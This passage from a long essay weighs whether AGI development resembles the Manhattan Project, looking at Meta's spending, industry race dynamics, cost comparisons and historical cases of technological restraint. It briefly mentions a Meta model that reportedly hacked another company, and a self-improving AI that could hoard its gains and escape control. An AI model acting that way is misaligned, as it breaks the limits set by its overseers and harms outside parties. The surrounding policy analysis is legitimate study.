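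Meta is still building and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI. It has raised the low end of that range in every quarterly report since January (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Its finance chief has warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Zuckerberg has also expressed something close to the belief that Wang calls lazy, writing in a July op-ed that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, 2026, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*).

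The proposal about computing power is also weaker than Wang's summary suggests. Zuckerberg explains the proposal in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that once AI can improve itself, any company that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". Meta would therefore do enough of it "to remain competitive" and use most of its computing power for people's own goals.

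But most of the chips may not provide most of the intelligence. Zuckerberg considers the possibility that a self-improving AI could get 100 times as much out of the same electricity. If such an AI ran on 10 per cent of the world's computing power and kept the improvement to itself, it would have about 11 times the effective power of the other 90 per cent. Zuckerberg recognizes this danger and suggests that one way to contain it is for several companies to reach self-improvement at about the same time and keep one another in check.

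Wang's first post drew more than 20 million views, according to Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda*, which also reports that warnings from Amodei have led some people to ask why AI companies do not simply slow down. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the warning but pointed out that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the warning, writing that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger came from the "technofascists" who control the software.

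Wang can keep building without contradicting himself. He wrote that the whole industry would have to change course, so he may see no point in Meta stopping alone. But he could have announced what Meta would give up if its competitors did the same, and he did not. Zuckerberg's proposal comes closest to such an offer, but it allows each company as much self-improvement as it needs to keep up. The delay of Muse is better evidence that companies have a choice, because Meta held the model back for months although Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in his essay.

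### What a motive proves

According to Xataka, some readers took Wang's post for a sales pitch, since the head of a superintelligence laboratory benefits when people think superintelligence is coming. AI Now makes a similar point about the whole industry, though a claim that benefits the people making it can still be true.

A motive makes the claim less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks a company seeking investors has a 95 per cent chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. When she hears the announcement, she should raise her estimate to about 41 per cent. She has learned almost nothing, but she would need evidence about AI, such as the survey of researchers, to lower her estimate.

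Optimists have motives too. Zuckerberg writes in an essay that he does not understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He thinks the main danger is that a few institutions will control superintelligence, which makes a company that plans to give it to billions of people look like the safe one. Platformer criticises him for treating safety as a question of who holds power when the urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. None of this shows that he is wrong about concentrated power, which also worries Aguirre.

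AI Now has a better argument than the one from motive. If talk of AGI attracts money, and developers need that money to build AGI, then predicting AGI helps bring it about. Its arrival therefore depends on what investors and governments decide, and they could decide differently. This is no reason to think the prediction is false, and the argument would still hold if AGI arrived next year.

### The developers' answer

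Developers can accept nearly all of this. Aguirre writes that "humanity" can decide not to build its replacement, but nobody can decide for humanity. Grace similarly criticizes people who discuss what "we" should do without specifying who "we" are. Until governments impose something like Aguirre's limits, the replaceability argument still applies to each company. Zuckerberg says that competitors copy most innovations within months, so others would soon catch up with any company that stopped.

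Developers can also reply that Aguirre would forbid what customers want. Zuckerberg promises everyone a superintelligent personal agent that works around the clock and helps with anything from health to finances. Such an agent would have all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. Aguirre thinks tools could bring most of the same benefits, including new medicines, without the danger. The case for Tool AI depends heavily on how much people would lose by having to supervise the work more closely, which is an open question.

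The argument about who decides is a good reply to anyone who asks one company to stop alone, but it is much less convincing when that company also resists the governments that could stop everyone. Zuckerberg warns in his essay that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at significant risk. He accepts that a company with a longer lead might be wise to spend more time on safety, but he would leave that to close cooperation between companies and the government, without a fixed review timeline.

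## The case that AI is unlike the bomb project

In 1942 one government decided whether the United States would build an atomic bomb, how fast, and who would do the work. Nobody has that power over AI today, which is one reason some historians and columnists consider the Manhattan Project a poor guide to it. They also point to differences in the goal, the science, the product and the secrecy.

| | Manhattan Project | AI development in 2026 |
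|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working bomb, which one test could confirm | AGI or superintelligence, which companies define differently |
| Direction | One government, through its army | Competing private companies |
| Product | A weapon | General-purpose software for millions of customers |
| Science | Physicists knew the main principles in advance | Nobody has a settled theory of intelligence |
| Openness | Secret until Hiroshima | Mostly on sale, with limits on some of the most capable models |

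Martin and Halina set out much of this case in 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They list five differences, some of which have held up better than others. They argue that in the Manhattan Project, the physics came first, the technical problem was narrow, the experts all worked towards one goal, the money was unprecedented, and fear of Hitler made everyone hurry.

### The goal and the science

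Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. By 1942 physicists had studied the field for about half a century and already understood fission. The hard part was engineering. The project had to separate rare uranium-235 from common uranium-238 and make enough plutonium. It also had to find a new way to detonate the plutonium, because the simple method of bringing two pieces together worked only for uranium. The goal was also clear, and after the Trinity test everyone on the project knew they had succeeded.

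AI research had neither advantage, they argued. Nobody understood the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines, and researchers could not agree on how they would recognise AGI. That made a crash programme a much riskier investment. A narrower system, such as one that recognises faces, can have a clear goal, but then the comparison with the Manhattan Project applies only to that system.

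They were right about the goal. When Brockman welcomed his audience to the era of AGI in September 2026, people could still dispute whether it had begun, whereas nobody could dispute the start of the atomic era after the Trinity test. Their doubt about investing without a theory looks weaker now, because companies that still have no theory of intelligence have made their systems far more capable, largely by using more data and computing power. In a column carried by News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, notes that in three years OpenAI went from saying its models were good at grade-school maths to announcing that they had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

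The lack of a theory may matter more for safety. Opponents of AI regulation like to recall the bomb scientists' fear of igniting the atmosphere, which proved unfounded. Peggy Noonan answers them in "Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer" (Wall Street Journal, 8 October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼*, 2026). In Mint's version, she writes that only a few scientists feared this and that Oppenheimer overrode them after reviewing the calculations, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may bring disaster.

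"All" is probably an exaggeration, but her point about the calculations could go further. The project's scientists could estimate the risk and compare it with Compton's limit because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can do the same for a new AI system, and Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity is a personal judgement.

### Who is in charge

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, accepts that there is a race to master AI, as there was to master fission, but thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI because most of the leading developers, intellectual property and investment are private. Private companies also worked on the bomb, including DuPont and Chrysler, which the South China Morning Post mentions, but they were contractors to a government that owned the result.

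Martin and Halina also note that many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States in the 1930s, and that the war then let the government direct almost everyone with the relevant skills towards the bomb. AI researchers, by contrast, work for rival businesses. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who call for an AI Manhattan Project would be aghast if a state took experts from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory.

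Private control also makes AI development harder to stop. Noonan describes an interview in which Vanity Fair's editor asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused his company and all its competitors until AI was safe. Altman replied that "we'll need things like antitrust exemptions" before such discussions begin. Noonan sees this as the answer of a "lawyered-up billionaire", but it also supports her argument, because competition law can restrict agreements between rival companies. General Groves could slow his project without a competitor's agreement.

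Her contrast is less convincing when she describes the bomb's overseers as a government "representing the people". The state controlled the bomb, but Congress did not know about the project, so the public had almost no say in it. Government control of AI would not by itself give the public a say either.

The historian Adam Tooze sees the difference as one of political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he quotes his Financial Times column on the greed, junk bonds and "jerry-rigged financial engineering" behind today's dangerous technologies. The column describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI, by contrast, came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research spending had shifted from governments to companies. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, but the cost of the race towards AGI has tied them to Wall Street.

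Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but winding down the AI boom might. That risk gives companies and governments a reason to continue that has nothing to do with China or with what AI can do, and it grows as they invest more. Tooze's contrast works for the wartime project but less well for the arms race that followed. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington on alert so that the money kept coming.

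Tooze also thinks people who worry about extinction from AI take their analogy from the wrong decade, because nuclear weapons brought a danger on that scale only in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb. He has in mind the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a satire about the madness of deterrence, which is a much less comforting comparison than Los Alamos.

The last difference Martin and Halina list is urgency. The Allies believed that Germany had a head start, and Martin and Halina thought that concerns about AI did not "quite reach that scale". Noonan likewise sees nothing today comparable to a world war that would justify the rush. Aschenbrenner would disagree, since he thinks a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war with China. The bomb's history gives him some support, because the Manhattan Project hurried even though the German programme was nowhere near success, which shows that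 a government can feel the same urgency about a rival that is far behind.

### A weapon and a product

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value increases by degrees, whereas a country either has an atomic bomb or does not. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but an old AI model does not. If AI's value keeps growing gradually, finishing first matters much less than it did in 1945. People who expect superintelligence to bring a sudden leap in military power reject the assumption of gradual growth.

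A bomb also earns no revenue, while AI companies can sell each model they make on the way to AGI and use the income to help pay for the next one. But selling models to many customers also creates a danger. Gibbons writes that the harm from an AI model comes later, when some of the many people using it do so maliciously. She cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a powerful and improvable tool to the public.

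Public release is no longer automatic, however. Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, a post on a blog scornful of both men, reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a vetted list in April 2026. The same post reports that in June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to roughly twenty organisations that the US government had approved. These limits make AI look a little more like a controlled weapon, though the companies still own the models and intend to sell them.

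Martin and Halina would rather compare AI to the electrical grid. Private companies started the grid piecemeal, people argued about its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This describes the AI business better than the bomb does, and it draws attention to the small changes that talk of utopia and doom obscures. But an electrical grid does not help design its successor or attack another company's computers. Tooze also faults historical analogies generally for coming with a reassuring ending, and this one does too, since regulators caught up with the grid.

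### What the money bought

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down what the project spent up to the end of 1945:

| Site or activity | Cost ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63 |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21 |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5 |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4 |
| Research and development | 70 | 4 |
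| Government overhead | 37 | 2 |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1 |

Only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Los Alamos, while some 80 per cent went to the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure in the same way, saying that its scientists were not hopelessly far behind in theory but the country never came close to building the factories.

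AI resembles the bomb project more than the popular picture of brilliant men in the desert suggests, since most of the money again goes into buildings and equipment. When Altman proposed a Manhattan Project in 2015 that would gather 50 of the best researchers, he was copying the scientists' part of the original, which took 4 per cent of the money. Mukunda uses Wellerstein's figures to argue against expecting too much from intelligence alone. Even a brilliant AI would need armies, power grids and supply chains to change the world, and it could not build them overnight.

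The most quoted spending comparison now is that the AI industry spends the cost of the Manhattan Project every 19 days. La Nación starts from a project cost of about $36 billion in today's money and the $660 billion to $725 billion that the largest American cloud and AI companies planned to invest in 2026. That investment comes to between $1.81 billion and $1.99 billion a day, which would cover the project's cost in 18.1 to 19.9 days, with 19 as the midpoint.

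Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money run from $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on how one converts 1945 dollars. In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), a post on his blog, Wellerstein prefers an index of prices across the whole economy to one of consumer prices, because atomic bombs are not consumer goods. Mukunda puts this year's capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $760 billion. At that rate, the four companies together would spend the equivalent of the project's entire cost in about 14 to 24 days.

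Adjusting only for inflation also ignores how much richer the United States has become. The Manhattan Project's peak share of national output would be about $122 billion a year today, based on Berg and Ho's figures, and the AI companies spend that in roughly nine weeks. AI investment is still more than five times as large as the bomb project at its peak by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than "every 19 days" suggests.

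Not all the AI money goes towards AGI, and the companies duplicate one another's work, whereas Groves's budget paid for one coordinated project. The bomb was also a small part of the cost of a very expensive war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that the United States spent about three times as much on tanks.

Even so, cost no longer distinguishes AI from the bomb project in the way Martin and Halina meant. They thought only a wealthy state could spend this much on one technical project, and probably only in wartime. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 would by itself pay for about four Manhattan Projects, using La Nación's figure for the cost.

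### How to tell when AGI is "a Manhattan Project away"

Martin and Halina's objections describe AI at one moment, but the science could mature. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone would know when the science had matured enough for a huge, urgent project to reach AGI within a few years, a stage they call the "runway".

Spending more money does not always speed up a project. Levin and Maas argue that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its output on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts that different teams could work on at once. They call this having a larger "surface area".

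They considered three possibilities: that AI would reach the runway later, that it was already there, or that there would never be one because a single unexpected discovery would complete AGI. They thought the first most likely and proposed six signs to watch for. The last column below is a judgement of where those signs stand in 2026.

| Sign | What it would mean | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | Researchers can list the separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | Doubtful, with no agreed definition of AGI |
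| Predictable returns | They can estimate how much progress more computing power or data will buy | Partly met |
| Reliance on capital | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Largely met |
| Parallel routes | Several approaches can tackle the same obstacle | Partly met |
| Fast feedback | Researchers soon learn whether an idea works | Met for code and mathematics, but not for slow experiments |
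| Behaviour of insiders | Companies and governments act as if a sprint could succeed | Met, though it has other explanations |

Developers know that more computing power tends to improve a model, but nobody knows how much would produce AGI. The Manhattan Project also had more independent routes to its goal. It built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford, so one failure would not necessarily have ended the project. Many companies are working on AI, but they could all get stuck at once if adding computing power stopped helping.

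The behaviour of insiders has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas were reassured that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. By that reasoning, this year's spending is evidence that AI has reached the runway. But companies can also spend heavily because current AI sells well or because they fear falling behind. Insiders can also be wrong. In a footnote, Levin and Maas describe the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a sprint that the American military began too early.

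Levin and Maas also assumed that a project on this scale would be beyond the private sector's means. That turned out to be wrong, and because companies have already begun the sprint, a government would gain less by starting one. Levin and Maas envisioned a project that would cut a wait of more than ten years to about three and a half, whereas Berg and Ho estimated a gain of only around two years.

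Levin and Maas worried most about how suddenly governments might change their minds. While AGI looks distant, they give up little by cooperating. Once a government thinks it could sprint to AGI, it will also think its rival could, and may start first as a precaution. It could do so even if it was wrong about the science.

### How much the comparison has to match

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the two cases need to match only on the points the analogy is used to make. Levin and Maas take this view, writing that a sprint to AGI would not need a secret laboratory in the desert to resemble the Manhattan Project, because the essential similarities would be massive funding and strategic urgency.

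The analogy supports a crash programme like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed only if money can speed up work on AI and someone can direct that work at a clear goal. AI meets the first condition much better than it did in 2019, but it still meets the second poorly. Aschenbrenner's government project also requires that the state be able to take charge. Private ownership is an obstacle to that, but he could answer that this is exactly what he wants to change. His answer gets some support from Noonan, who is alarmed that no government is supervising AI.

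Other uses of the analogy require much less similarity between AI and the bomb. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows Oppenheimer's image of the United States and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. This image requires only rivals who distrust and can hurt each other, regardless of who owns the technology or how well anyone understands it. Kluth thinks even this image may be too optimistic, because the Cold War settled into stable deterrence and AI is changing too fast for that. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with sole authority to launch or the head of an AI company.

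Listeners may take more from the analogy than the speaker intends. Martin and Halina warn that anyone who invokes the Manhattan Project also borrows its authority and its reputation for success. Gibbons reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison evoked a war, an enemy and a victory as well as urgency.

Martin and Halina do accept one similarity between AI and the bomb, that building a technology is different from managing it well. The Franck Report, by physicists in Chicago, urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and foresaw much of the arms race that followed, but the government used the bomb anyway. Martin and Halina likewise expect people in power to decide how to use AI, whatever its inventors want.

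Common Dreams draws nearly the opposite lesson about scientists' influence from the same history. Both lessons can be right, because the government needed the scientists most before they had finished the bomb. Szilard's petition came after the Trinity test, and according to La Nación it stayed out of public view until 1961. The open letter on pacing that Amodei signed in July 2026 had more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They were in a much stronger position than Szilard because their companies were still building the technology and still needed them, though La Nación dismisses the letter as corporate marketing.

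## Whether technologies arrive because they are possible

The people who signed the July letter on pacing can slow AI down only if nobody replaces them. Altman's paraphrase of Oppenheimer, "Technology happens because it is possible", implies that somebody would always replace them. The general form of this belief is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Sociologists and historians have argued about it for a century, and their evidence supports some senses of "inevitable" much better than others.

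### Inventions that several people made at once

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. (Roughly) Daily (2025), quoting the writer Brian Potter, takes this as a sign that many "heroic" inventors narrowly beat their rivals. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds the examples of the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

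In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can know it in advance. The list is therefore hard to use for predicting AGI, because it identifies the preconditions only after someone has succeeded.

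Robert Merton, another sociologist, later collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Knowledge and tools are hard to take away once they exist, but what investigators work on depends on what governments, companies and universities fund, so these institutions have some control even if Merton is right.

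A list of coincidences also cannot show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks for studies that also counted ideas only one person had. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein whose structure they work out, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins. The figure for patents is much lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

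Clancy then asks what happens if the only person working on an idea drops it. If someone else has a 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. So if the idea is an ordinary one, probably nobody else will publish it for at least a couple of decades.

Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, since those attract more researchers. AGI is one such idea. If that attention raised the yearly chance of independent discovery to 30 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of going 20 years without one would fall below one in a thousand. But this makes the argument for inevitability partly circular, because the expectation of AGI is what attracts so many potential builders.

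Simultaneous inventions are also weak evidence for inevitability because the inventors worked in similar conditions. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. He also concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again and getting the same result. Edison and his competitors were all part of one run, in which they lived in the same industrial civilisation and could draw on the same science. Their similar inventions therefore show only that Edison was replaceable in the world of the 1870s.

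Periods when scientists lost contact with one another come closer to a rerun of history. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy describes the two sides' research topics drifting further apart each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated scientists for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. A large and talented community can evidently go decades without finding an idea that is within its reach.

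In the essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy gives his own judgement that people can probably have a big influence on when technologies arrive, in what order and with what details, but that the major kinds of technology tend to turn up eventually. This view supports the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, but counts against treating its date or design as fixed.

### What "eventually" is worth

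The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote "Racing to the Precipice", has given the most exact version of the claim that possible technologies eventually arrive. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he conjectures that humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease".

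The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. It implies, for example, that people will eventually be able to cross an ocean in a few hours, but not that they will do it in Concorde. It also sets no date, so no delay can refute it. If nobody has built AGI by 2300, a defender can say that research is still going on.

Bostrom's conjecture applies only if scientific research continues. A nuclear war or a worldwide end to research would break that condition, but a ban on AGI alone would not, because research in other fields would continue. The conjecture therefore implies that any ban on a single technology will fail if science lasts long enough. There is little evidence for this, because modern science is only a few centuries old and nobody has tested a permanent ban over a longer period.

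Even if every possible technology arrives, people may still influence the order, and the order can decide whether a technology is a disaster. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would be less dangerous in a world that had already built an effective missile shield. Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955, "For progress there is no cure." Von Neumann went on to say that safety would depend on "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement", which suggests he was less resigned than the first quotation sounds out of context.

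### Why useful technologies spread

Neither Bostrom's conjecture nor a list of simultaneous inventions explains why people who dislike a technology so often end up with it anyway. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation in 2015 and went over it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Critics of determinism like to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe's answer is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The mechanism has four steps:

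1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger in war.
3. That group's strength puts pressure on the others.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose their resources to groups that have.

An outcome can come about without any group wanting it, and farming may be an example. Dafoe thinks the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution, yet farming societies spread.

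Dafoe's main case is Japan. Early in the Tokugawa period, which began around 1600, the government brought gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. In his telling, the country lost the technology and kept its samurai order for some 200 years. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, but they agree that Matthew Perry ended its isolation. Perry, an American naval officer, arrived with steamships in 1853, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years Japan had undergone a revolution and begun to industrialise.

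Dafoe's argument implies conditions under which the mechanism should hold:

- Groups compete hard enough that falling behind costs them a great deal. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times.
- The technology gives an advantage to whoever uses it, and does so soon enough to matter.
- The groups that abstain have no shelter. Japan held out for so long largely because it was an island.
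- There is enough time. The mechanism explains patterns over generations better than the decisions of one government in one year.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that modern states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Both accounts concern the spread of a technology that somebody already has. The guns and steamships that changed Japan already existed, and Perry could demonstrate his cannon by firing at the shore. Applying the same mechanism to AGI before a rival has it means arguing from the fear of future competition.

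Dafoe uses what he calls vicarious selection to explain why competition can drive a country that is at peace. Aircraft designers use wind tunnels to find out which designs would crash. Governments likewise imagine which policies would leave them weak and avoid those policies without having to learn from a war. The pressure therefore depends on how accurately a government judges its rivals, and the United States misjudged Germany's bomb programme.

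Dafoe's mechanism also favours technologies that help their owners, and not all possible technologies do. A superintelligence would not help its owners if Tegmark is right that nobody can control it. People who misjudge what is useful usually lose to their competitors, which corrects the mistake, but the correction would come too late if the first mistake killed everyone.

### Knowledge that people can lose

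The saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb assumes that an invention is information that lasts for ever. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenge this assumption. From the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of weapons designers, they conclude that making one takes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down. If designers retired without training successors, much of this knowledge would disappear. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent part of the process. They therefore say that nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important "though qualified" sense.

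An American experiment in the 1960s seems to support the view that technologies arrive because they are possible, but it tested only bomb design, which had accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three young physicists with no expertise in nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they already knew that a bomb was possible. Building an actual weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

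Ritchie (2023) concludes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and letting the tacit knowledge erode.

AI developers depend on tacit knowledge too, including the experimental skill and "plumbing" that Wang mentioned in November. This gives experienced teams an advantage and makes each of them a little harder to replace than the published research suggests. But tacit knowledge protects AI less than it protected the bomb, because researchers change employers and a thief can run a stolen model without understanding how it was trained. If AI systems learn the skills needed to train AI, a thief could copy that tacit knowledge too.

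### Technologies that nobody finished

Matthijs Maas, who wrote with Levin about the "runway" to AGI, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked strategically promising. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. His longlist has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation.

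Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because failed arms control leaves weapons behind, while a successful decision not to build something leaves little record. People who do hear of an abandoned project tend to assume it would never have worked. This is a good warning, but it is just as easy to mistake failure for restraint. Maas's examples include the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which missed its goals, and abandoning a failing project is different from forgoing a promising one. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Weak batteries may explain as much of the decline, and Dafoe suspects that people generally overstate how far early choices like this decided the outcome.

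Maas finds that some governments stopped because of cost, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. Concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have decided the matter in only a few of his cases. Katja Grace's list of valuable technologies that societies slowed down also needs to be sorted by the reason for the slowdown. Three better-documented cases show how much the results of restraint can vary.

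#### Nuclear weapons

Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Ten states have built a weapon, including Israel, which has never confirmed having one. That leaves 21 to 28 programmes, or roughly 70 per cent, that did not produce a weapon.

Sweden started research in 1945 and had dropped its plans for a bomb by the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart around 1990, and told the world in 1993. Iraq was forced to give up its programme, which international inspectors dismantled after the country lost the Gulf War of 1991.

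The bomb already existed when these decisions were made, but they limited the number of countries that have it more than one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism alone. The decisions are still consistent with it, because many of the states that stopped had an American guarantee of protection, and the superpowers pressed their allies not to build weapons. Competition continued, but governments changed the incentives so that an ally could be safer without the bomb than with it.

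#### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

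Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were also secretly developing biological weapons. Under a treaty without inspections, a country that had stopped could not prove it, so its restraint did nothing to reassure its rival.

The convention changed the development of biological weapons without stopping it. The United States and its allies gave the weapons up, the Soviet Union hid its own, and no state has openly made them part of its defence since. Maas writes that various biological weapons programmes ended up slower or less effective. But this is the most worrying of the three cases for anyone hoping to restrain AI, because a founding party to the treaty committed the largest violation, which lasted about twenty years.

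#### Cloning and editing people

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. In January 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, which suggests that the remaining obstacles to cloning a person are not enormous. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in the 29 years since Dolly. Restraint has prevented human cloning so far, though the high failure rate in animals has helped.

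Restraint has delayed the gene editing of human embryos and kept it rare, but may not do so for much longer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His experiment did not start a rush, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

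Dafoe's mechanism explains why cloning, which supporters of restraint on AI often mention, was comparatively easy to stop. A cloned child gives no army or company an advantage. Even a government that wanted cloned geniuses would have to wait twenty years for them, whereas a company with a better AI model can sell it the same week.

### When the bomb would have come without the project

If the atomic bomb would have been built anyway, funding the Manhattan Project changed only the date. It is hard to tell by how much, because all the later bomb programmes benefited from the Manhattan Project.

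German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might be used in a weapon. A bomb much before 1945 was therefore very unlikely, whatever anyone spent. In August 1949 the Soviet Union became the second country to test a bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that spies had described. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway judges that without that intelligence the Soviet Union could have built its own bomb by 1951 or 1952. Britain tested one in October 1952, and France in 1960.

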